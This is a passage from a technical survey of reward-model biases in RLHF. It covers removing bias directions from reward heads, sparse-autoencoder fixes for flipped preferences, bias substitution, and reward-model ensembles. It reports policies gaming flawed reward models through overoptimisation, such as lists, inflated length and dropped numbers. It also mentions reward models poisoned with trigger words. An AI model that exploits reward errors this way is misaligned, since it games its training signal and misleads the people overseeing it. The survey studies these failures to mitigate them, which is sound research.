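In Liu and colleagues' data, computing a direction only from the pairs that fooled the reward model changes some directions much more than others. GRM was fooled by all 20 training pairs with a dropped caveat, so selection had no effect, and the direction's cosine with the head is 0.33. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 was fooled by only 3 of 20 pairs padded with legal jargon, and the direction's cosine with the head is −0.50 when computed from all 20 pairs but +0.32 when computed from those three.

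The large gains on test pairs show that most of these directions contain more than a selection effect, but not that they represent the flaws themselves. In every legal pair, GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed version by rewriting the good one, so a direction that separates the two could partly reflect how GPT-5-mini rewrites text. Such a direction would help on other pairs made the same way and much less elsewhere. The average gain on untargeted flaws was one point, which is consistent with this explanation but also with each direction being specific to its flaw.

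For the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2, one failure direction has a cosine of 0.68 with the head, so the edit removes at least 46% of the head's squared length, but accuracy on the other flaws rose slightly. The size of a change to the weights, like the angle between two heads, poorly predicts how much rankings change.

### Which biases yield to removing one direction

A developer can avoid the selection problem by constructing answers that differ in one trait but are equally correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for four recent reward models and an older OpenAssistant one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The trait's direction is the average feature vector of answers with the trait minus the average of answers without it.

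The test for length bias used grade-school math problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (both about 170 to 180 words), and a verbose version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that is unaffected by length should rank the two correct versions above the incorrect answer equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins, before → after | Verbose correct answer wins, before → after |
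|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The old model favours long answers, and without that bias it does no better than guessing. The four recent models, whose developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, have the opposite error and often rank a wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of the recent models and a quarter of the gap in the fourth.

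Uncertain wording gave similar results. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the direction almost eliminated this penalty. Under Fein and colleagues' definition of unbiased scoring, however, a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged one. On questions they got right, the four recent models scored the direct version higher 85% to 100% of the time before the edit but only 55% to 77% afterwards. The direction contained both an unfair penalty for hedging and a reasonable preference for direct correct answers, so the edit reduced both.

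A second test of confidence gave more clearly mixed results. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, then correlated the label the reward model scored highest with whether the model had ranked that answer first. A well-calibrated model has a high correlation. Deleting the label directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama. At half strength, it stayed at 0.35 for Skywork-Llama and rose to 0.33 for AllenAI-Llama. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation nearly disappeared in every model. In the two Llama-based models, the preference for a label evidently carried some information about correctness.

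The attempt to remove position bias only partly worked. On multiple-choice math, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama's went from 7.6 to 7.7.

Each of these edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point, though Fein and colleagues' test for ruling out harm allows a loss of up to five points, which is generous. The scale of the scores can change far more. In one Skywork model, deleting the uncertainty direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, so a policy trained with the same β would change much less.

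### Why sycophancy resists

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy in five reward models by having the user suggest an answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

Deleting the direction that separates agreement from disagreement reduced helpful agreement and did not always reduce harmful agreement. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model on BIG-Bench tasks, harmful agreement (with wrong suggestions) fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while helpful agreement (with correct suggestions on questions the model had originally got wrong) fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama in math, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

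The head has the same difficulty here as with refusals of harmful and harmless requests. To distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, it needs a backbone feature that combines agreement with truth. Fein and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of agreement linearly. Their classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant to removal. They measured it by correlating rewards with the probability that one language model assigns to the text, relative to a panel of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and all five reward models favoured text that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rates as likely, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The claim that this bias resists removal has weaker support than the one about sycophancy. It rests on a classifier that could partly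 detect style, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85. After they removed one direction, its scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as they did for position bias. They did not test how deleting a style direction affects the rewards.

### Corrections that apply only to some answers

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, can get around the limit of one weight for every answer. It computes the activations z = ReLU(W_e h + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies z by a second matrix to get the approximation of h.

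Suppressing a feature changes an answer's score only if the feature is active on that answer. Suppose ordinary answers lie between −1 and 1 along a direction v, and a suspicious phrase pushes an answer to 3. A feature with activation max(0, v · h − 1), where h is the answer's hidden state, is 0 for the ordinary answers and 2 for the suspicious one. Suppressing that feature changes only the suspicious answer's score, whereas deleting v from the reward head changes the ordinary answers' scores too.

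*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this to reward models that reverse a correct preference after a change that should not matter. It uses three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrites the words to which the reward is most sensitive, without altering the meaning, until the preference flips.
- A fixed sentence follows each answer, such as a warning of possible harm after the better one and an assurance of safety after the worse one.
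- A trigger word appears in the prompt of a reward model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training.

The paper reports that a classifier can distinguish flipped pairs from ordinary ones much better when it uses sparse features instead of raw hidden states. It proposes two corrections. The simpler one finds the features whose average activation rises most under a given change and multiplies their activations by zero or a negative number. The other learns an adjustment that varies by answer. According to the paper, both substantially reduce wrong preferences on harmlessness and hallucination benchmarks and largely preserve the ranking of ordinary answers, without retraining the reward model.

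Both corrections need examples of the change they are meant to resist, so they offer less protection against unfamiliar changes. The method also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's approximation, which slightly alters the scores even of answers with no suspicious feature. The second kind of change also isn't clearly harmless. A person could reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a warning that it may be misleading, so a reward model that does the same is not obviously unstable. Here too, a feature found from failures may contain legitimate information.

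### When one bias replaces another

The tests so far used fixed sets of answers. A correction that works on a fixed set may fail in best-of-n or training, which both search for high-scoring answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), corrects for length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracting it. Fein and colleagues fitted this correction on one set of AlpacaEval prompts (general instructions) and tested it on others, with 64 answers per prompt. With the answers to all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

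Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and the picture there is different.

| Reward model | Original correlation within prompts | After deleting a length direction | After the length calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 |
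| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 |

After the calibration, all four recent models favour shorter answers, and in three of them this bias is larger than the original one. A correlation of −0.228 between reward and length makes the highest-scoring of 64 answers about half a standard deviation shorter than average, according to the Gaussian formula for best-of-n.

As with ArmoRM's heads, differences between prompts can distort a pooled correlation. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.1 to the score within each prompt, but prompts that call for long answers also get higher scores, so the pooled slope is 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting the pooled slope leaves a slope of −0.4 per 100 words within each prompt.

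Deleting a direction did better by this measure, but its effect on quality was modest. On math problems, the accuracy of the best of 64 answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no recent model changed by more than 0.2 points. The calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama's accuracy by 3.6 points.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can also shift the bias onto a different trait. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama's reward minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty. Answers averaged 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the largest, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative about correctness, and accuracy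 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

It is less certain whether overconfidence was the mechanism. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself. In addition, the penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's actual length bias. The same reward model already undervalued long correct answers in the math test above, so penalizing length may have made that error worse.

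### How correlated features produce the replacement

Since optimal training moves the features' average by Σŵ/β, removing a weight of a on length changes the average of any other feature j by −a · Cov(length, j)/β. The policy's use of j therefore changes whenever j is correlated with length, even if the head's weight on j stays the same.

Suppose the features are accuracy, length and hedging, each with variance 1. The true head's weights on these features are (1, 0, 0.5), because some hedging is useful, and the learned head's weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5). In the policy's answers, length and hedging have a correlation of 0.6, since caveats take up words, and accuracy is uncorrelated with both. In the benchmark, all three are uncorrelated. A developer sets the learned weight on length to its true value, zero.

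| | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on the benchmark | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | 76.3% | 70.5% |
| Change in length from training | +0.2/β | −0.3/β |
| Change in hedging from training | −0.2/β | −0.5/β |
| Gain in true reward from training | 0.9/β | 0.75/β |

Removing the reward head's bonus for length corrects a real error and raises the benchmark score, but the trained policy gets worse. The head also undervalues hedging, and the length bonus had partly offset that error.

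Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward model, correction, true reward and test set lead to four different outcomes. In the first, the correction improves the true reward without shifting another bias. In the second, it improves the true reward but shifts another bias. In the third, it shifts another bias without improving the true reward, and in the fourth, it lowers the true reward. Any score computed on the test set, even one that uses the true reward, is the same in all four cases. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It applies only when the test answers differ from the policy's own, as they do in standard benchmarks.

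Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run and examining the resulting answers. The test should measure correctness along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which trait the correction targeted. They also recommend repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families and reporting how the correction changed the scale of the scores. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all this evidence. Twelve reported better results from a trained or selected policy but did not track the other traits.

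By this standard, the HARVE edits remain unproven, since Liu and colleagues did not use an edited head for selection or training. Fein and colleagues' length edit has passed part of the test. In best-of-64 on AlpacaEval, the edited reward model's choices beat the original's for four of the five models, with length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. They lost for AllenAI-Llama, at 46.2%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even the full set of measurements can rule out substitution only among the measured traits.

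## Whether disagreement between heads reveals errors

The corrections in the previous section all start from a named trait, such as length or hedging. Comparing several heads might also expose errors that nobody has named. The usual proposal is to train several heads or whole reward models on the same task (an ensemble), score every completion with each member, and treat the spread of scores as uncertainty. The developer then penalises completions on which the members disagree.

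Suppose three heads give completion P scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0, and completion Q scores of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. Ranking by the average puts P first, by 3.0 to 2.5. Ranking by the lowest score puts Q first, by 2.4 to 1.0, and so does ranking by the average minus half the variance, by 2.5 to 0.7. These last two rules avoid the error if the 6.0 is one head's mistake, but they don't help if all three heads overrate Q in the same way.

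### What the spread measures on fixed features

Suppose the backbone is frozen and the learned head ŵ varies only because the developer draws different comparisons each time. A head's score for a completion then differs from the average head's score by (ŵ − E[ŵ]) · φ. Squaring this and averaging over draws gives

variance of the score = φᵀ Cov(ŵ) φ,

where Cov(ŵ) is the covariance matrix of the learned weights. With Δ in place of φ, the same formula gives the variance of a score gap. When labelers choose according to w* and margins are small, Cov(ŵ) is about (4/n)Σ_D⁻¹, so the heads spread most along directions in which the compared completions differ least. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the spread is 0.02 for a unit difference in the well-covered feature and 0.2 for the other. The confidence region for the head contains the same information.

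The full error has a second part. The average squared error on a pair is

E[((ŵ − w*) · Δ)²] = ((E[ŵ] − w*) · Δ)² + Δᵀ Cov(ŵ) Δ.

The spread between heads estimates only the last term. The first term is the error of the average head, which all the heads share. In the earlier example, where labelers favour long answers, heads fitted to 10,000 comparisons cluster around (1, 0.5) instead of the designer's (1, 0). For two equally accurate answers that differ by 4 units of length, the heads' score gaps average 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the true gap is zero.

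With fixed features, a developer doesn't need several heads to calculate the spread. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a Bayesian linear head, which starts from a Gaussian prior on a single head and computes the uncertainty of a score as

u = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), with H = Σᵢ σ′(w · Δᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI.

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and λ sets the strength of the prior. When data are plentiful and the labelers follow the model, a large ensemble of resampled heads would estimate the same quantity with added noise.

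An ensemble can do worse than the formula where data are absent. Weight decay pulls every head's weight to zero along a direction that no comparison covers, so the heads agree perfectly. Without weight decay, the heads differ there only by their random starting weights, whose spread of about 0.016 makes the direction look as certain as the well-covered one. The Bayesian head assigns the uncovered direction a standard deviation of 1/√λ, which is large when the prior is weak. To keep its ensemble members diverse, *RewardUQ* penalizes each one for moving away from its random starting weights.

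### Spread in scores and spread in rankings

Comparison data don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so it can differ between members of an ensemble. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. For each RewardBench pair, they measured how much the ten models varied in their scores for the accepted answer and in the gap between their scores for the accepted and rejected answers. Scores ranged from 1 to 20.

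| RewardBench category | Average variance of the score | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Much of the spread therefore comes from offsets that shift both answers' scores together without changing their order. For reasoning, if the members' scores vary equally for accepted and rejected answers, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99. The gap between them has a tiny variance because the two answers in a reasoning pair lie close together in feature space, which keeps ΔᵀCov(ŵ)Δ small. This low variance doesn't mean that the models rank the pairs correctly. With the standard loss, Xie and colleagues' reward models misranked 23% to 33% of them.

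Offsets can also defeat a cautious rule such as taking the minimum score. If one head scores everything three points lower than the others, it sets the minimum for nearly every completion, and the ensemble behaves like that single head. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which keeps the members' zero points close together.

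The confidence measure in *RewardUQ* has a related weakness. A ranking counts as confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. Comparing two responses to the same prompt gives no information about the weight on a feature that records only the prompt's topic, so an unusual topic widens both intervals even though it can't change the ranking. The uncertainty of the gap between the scores, √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), leaves the topic out and never exceeds the sum of the two separate uncertainties.

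### How many members an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that averaging removes from the error that it leaves. Suppose J members make errors with mean zero and variance σ² on completions to one prompt, and let c be the average correlation between two members' errors. (The head correlation ρ concerns scores, whereas c concerns errors.) The variance of the average error contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

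[Jσ² + J(J − 1)cσ²]/J² = σ²[1 + (J − 1)c]/J.

If the members' errors were uncorrelated, this would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)c)

members with uncorrelated errors. Ten members with c = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and when c = 0.5 no number of members counts as more than 2.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Once the offsets are equal, its expected value is σ²(1 − c)(J − 1)/J. Adding this to the variance of the average error gives σ², so any error that doesn't show up as disagreement remains after averaging. The table uses J = 10 and σ² = 1. Its last column applies the earlier best-of-n result, assuming that each head's error is Gaussian, independent of the true reward, and has the same variance as the true reward. Under these assumptions, a single head would achieve 71% of the best possible gain.

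| Correlation of errors, c | Effective members | Error left after averaging | Disagreement | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 72% |

The ensemble with the least disagreement is the least reliable. Disagreement can still help compare completions within one ensemble, because it shows where the members' separate errors are large.

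Choosing the highest-scoring completion magnifies the error that remains after averaging the heads. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have Gaussian or lighter tails, the average score of the best of n completions overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln n) in expectation, where v is the variance of the average error. A constant offset for the prompt adds to this but doesn't affect the choice. With σ = 1 and n = 512, the limit is 3.5 for one head and 2.6 for ten heads with c = 0.5.

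### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Nothing computed from the members' scores can measure their shared error without further assumptions. The proof by Afrin and Shihab takes one line. Write member j's score as the true reward q plus an offset bⱼ plus an error eⱼ. Now choose any function h of the completions that averages zero, add it to the true reward, and subtract it from every error:

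(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ.

Disagreement between heads does not reveal an error they all share. Each head's score is the true reward plus that head's error, eⱼ. If the true reward were higher by h and the scores stayed the same, every error would be lower by h, and so would the average error. The differences between heads would not change, because h cancels from (eⱼ − h) − (eₖ − h). For example, if three heads score a long answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, those scores fit a true reward of 2.0, but they fit a true reward of 0 equally well if all three heads overvalue length.

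To tell these cases apart, a developer needs an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how errors arise. A stronger reward model is the obvious measure, but its own errors make the members' errors look more correlated than they are. Subtracting its score from each member's score adds the same noise to every estimated error. If that noise has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, it raises every estimated variance and covariance by τ². Suppose ten members have σ² = 1 and c = 0.1, which makes them equivalent to 5.3 independent members. If the stronger model has τ² = 0.5, the estimated correlation is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the ensemble appears equivalent to only 2.2 independent members.

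Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because the covariance between the errors estimated with each measure contains no τ² term. But independence is hard to establish. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Several heads on one backbone

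In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter language model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They trained the backbone together with the heads, so its features weren't fixed in advance. They then trained policies with PPO against this reward, a single reward model, and the minimum of three separate reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. With the single model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided most of this loss and performed about as well as the full ensemble, using much less memory and time.

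It is unclear why the three heads helped. They shared a backbone and differed mainly in their random starting weights. On frozen features with plenty of data, heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons would end up identical, so taking the lowest score would have no effect. Their disagreement must come from incomplete training, differences in the order or choice of data, or changes to the backbone during training. Training length may also explain the comparison with the full ensemble, because Ahmed and colleagues trained the separate models for three passes over the data and the multi-head model for one.

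Banerjee and colleagues divide each score, measured from a weighted-average baseline for the prompt, by its variance across the ensemble instead of subtracting a penalty. Their ensemble members may share a backbone, since *RewardUQ* lists an earlier paper by two of these researchers among those that train only linear heads on a pretrained model. For completions P and Q from the start of this section, subtracting half the variance reverses the order. Division keeps P ahead but reduces its advantage over the baseline from 0.25 to 0.11. An uncertain score therefore has less influence on training but isn't treated as a bad score.

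They proved that, for small policy updates and Gaussian noise centred on the true reward, a method based on the full covariance of the noise minimises the chance that the updated policy is worse than the starting policy. The practical version uses only the separate variances and keeps the ordinary KL constraint, so it isn't exactly optimal. They tested it with a 20-member ensemble. The table gives the chance that the trained policy was worse than the starting policy, as measured by a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

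| Policy and permitted change | No use of variance | Variance penalty | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The usual variance penalty, set to the strength that had worked best in earlier research, made almost no difference. Division helped a great deal with the larger policy, although the table doesn't show how much average reward each method gained. The theory assumes that noise centres on the true reward, so it excludes shared errors. Using separate variances also ignores the correlation between scores for the same prompt, which is often high in the team's own data.

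*RewardUQ*, the broadest recent comparison, tests the Bayesian linear head, ensembles of small nonlinear heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters (small sets of trainable weights added throughout the backbone), and dropout, which produces several scores by randomly switching off features. The backbones are Qwen3 models and Skywork reward models built on them. A method's main score rises with confident correct rankings on RewardBench and falls with confident wrong ones.

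No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head did best in most, but fell behind the nonlinear heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting backbone mattered more than most choices of method. Both head-only methods improved greatly when they started from an existing reward model instead of a general language model, the starting point in most earlier work. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The study measured uncertainty only on fixed comparisons, without selecting completions or training a policy, so it can't show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

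### Separate fine-tunings of one language model

Fine-tuning each ensemble member separately gives it its own features. The best-known tests of this approach date from 2022 and 2023 and used reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The first, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), gave each member a new random final layer and fine-tuned each member's whole network on a different random half of the comparisons.

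One study tested whether active learning, in which the model chooses the examples that people label, could reduce the number of labels needed. At each step, the method chose one of 16 randomly drawn, unlabelled pairs of summaries, and it continued until it had 4,096 labels. One rule chose the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most, another followed a randomly chosen member, and a third chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to even. None of the three was significantly better than choosing pairs at random.

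To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as the labeler, which gave them the exact probability of each label. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. This may overstate how well disagreement predicts errors against human judgement, since the artificial labeler could share mistakes with the ensemble.

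Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, so an ensemble can estimate how often it will be wrong without identifying which pairs it will get wrong. The failure of active learning doesn't contradict the linear theory, in which labels for pairs with a large ΔᵀΣ_D⁻¹Δ reduce sampling error fastest. That gain is small if the 16 candidates are about equally informative, or if disagreement is only weakly related to the real uncertainty. In a small 2026 experiment, Afrin and Shihab trained policies directly on preference data chosen by disagreement, but their three runs didn't establish whether this helps.

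Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results when they used ensembles to choose completions or train on them. The five ensemble members trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and in some tests they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, they drew up to 12,500 completions per prompt.

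With accurate labels, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single model, and with reversed labels by up to about 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not lead to overoptimisation, but taking the plain average did when labels were reversed. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of only 0.01 prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

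This experiment suits ensembles unusually well. Randomly reversing labels doesn't favour long answers or any other trait, so it mostly adds noise, which ensemble members can fit in different ways. The labels also have no consistent bias relative to the gold model, because that model generated them.

### Separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better when their members have less in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the largest summarisation models.

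The reward models differed much more in which completions they chose. Given 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't. The gain from a model's choice was 2.21 by its own scores. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. With only two summaries to choose from, these percentages were 90% and 76%. The earlier Gaussian formula predicts that the percentages don't depend on the number of summaries, and that they equal the correlation between two models' scores if those scores have equal spreads.

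The table compares ensembles of five reward models that use the average score. Each ensemble chose from 64 completions for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen completion higher than an ordinary one.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | One pretraining, five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
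| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, pretraining the reward models separately roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble, and sometimes more than doubled it. More cautious rules for combining the models' scores usually did no better than averaging. But with the smallest reward models, reinforcement learning overoptimised even against the separately pretrained ensemble. On summaries, reducing the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator score from −0.37 to −0.82 with that ensemble, and from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model.

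Eisenstein and colleagues also found five flaws that survived in policies trained with the separately pretrained ensembles. Dialogue policies came to answer in lists about half the time, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Policies trained for general summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and of the passages they copied from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and dropped numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but also leaves out information.

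Every member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. The members had different pretraining runs but the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data. The larger T5 evaluator was also trained on that preference data. When the team used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead, they found more overoptimisation, as one would expect if the T5 evaluator shared some of the members' errors.

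Evidence from 2026 suggests that even mixing model families adds little independence. Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Measured against a held-out Llama reward model, the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. This figure is too low by an unknown amount because the Llama model also makes errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Afrin and Shihab cite, similarly found about two independent votes among nine strong language-model judges from seven families.

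Afrin and Shihab's other audit uses correct answers to math problems as the true reward, which avoids the imperfect judge. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five reward models chose among them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. On the 120 test problems, choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, about 2.8 percentage points more than using a single member (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the lowest score, a penalty for uncertainty, or weights based on the covariance of the errors raised this to 10.8%, well within the margin of error. This confirms the earlier finding that ensembles help somewhat, but provides little support for Coste and colleagues' finding that cautious rules do better than the average.

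### Penalties that need no ensemble

Some methods estimate where the reward is unreliable with only one reward model. AdvPO, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), uses a completion's last-layer features and measures how far they lie in directions that the training data cover poorly. It then trains the policy against the worst head in an ellipsoid around the learned one. If M is the matrix that measures coverage, B the size of the ellipsoid and m the policy's average feature vector, the worst-case reward is

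ŵ · m − B√(mᵀM⁻¹m).

This penalty is never larger than the average of the completions' separate penalties. For example, two equally likely completions with values of 3 and −3 on an uncertain feature would each receive a separate penalty, but their average value is zero, so an error in that feature's weight can't change the policy's average reward. Like the Bayesian head, this method accounts for poor coverage but misses an error on which the comparisons agree.

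In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) change the reward model instead. Their pessimistic reward fine-tuning lowers the scores of completions that a policy would choose under the current reward, while still fitting the preference data. They report that a summarisation policy could then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. The preference data still determine which scores can fall, so a mistake that the labels clearly support would remain.

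Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, penalizes unusual answers. A small network is trained to predict certain internal features of typical answers. It predicts poorly on unfamiliar ones, and the method subtracts this prediction error from the reward. With 512 answers per question, caution raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%, compared with 79.3% for plain best-of-n at its best n. Some of the gain may come from rejecting answers that ignored the required format, since those are probably unusual too.

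Caution can catch an error that every head makes if the error occurs on unusual completions. In the example of biased labelers, every head gives two extra points to an answer four standard deviations longer than average, with almost no disagreement, but the answer's length makes it stand out. A moderately long answer would still get its undeserved bonus because its length is not unusual enough. Caution can also penalise unusual answers that are correct, which matters most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

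### The case for cheap heads and the case against

Extra heads add little memory or computation. On a backbone with 4,096 features, a hundred heads add about 400,000 weights to a network that may have 8 billion, and the backbone processes each completion only once. The heads' spread measures error caused by a lack of comparisons along some directions, and it can be used to identify new comparisons that would reduce that error. This measure is most useful when data are scarce, as they are for one user's preferences or a new domain. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that three heads can match three separate models in practice. When the heads are nonlinear or the backbone trains along with them, the simple formula for the variance no longer applies, and a few heads may be the easiest substitute.

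The main argument against them is that optimisation will seek out the errors on which they agree. Suppose a developer subtracts λ times the variance across heads from the average score, and let C be Cov(ŵ). For Gaussian features measured from their averages, completing the square as before shows that the optimal policy moves the average features by

(Σ⁻¹ + (2λ/β)C)⁻¹ w̄/β,

where w̄ is the average head. Take two worthless traits with variance 1, each with an average weight of 0.5, and set β = 1 and λ = 2. If the heads' weights on the first trait have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty cuts the policy's shift along it from 0.5 to 0.25. If their weights on the second have a standard deviation of 0.024, its shift stays at 0.5. The penalty halves the use of the trait the heads disagree about and does nothing about the other.

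Heads on one backbone are likely to agree on many such traits because they share the features' omissions, any values inherited from the base model, and usually the labelers' biases. Their agreement can also mislead a developer into thinking that a policy is safe to train further. A developer could test for shared errors directly by scoring a sample of the policy's completions with a correctness check, or by having people who didn't label the training data score them. The sample may have to be large. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of math answers to try to put a guaranteed limit on the remaining error, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.
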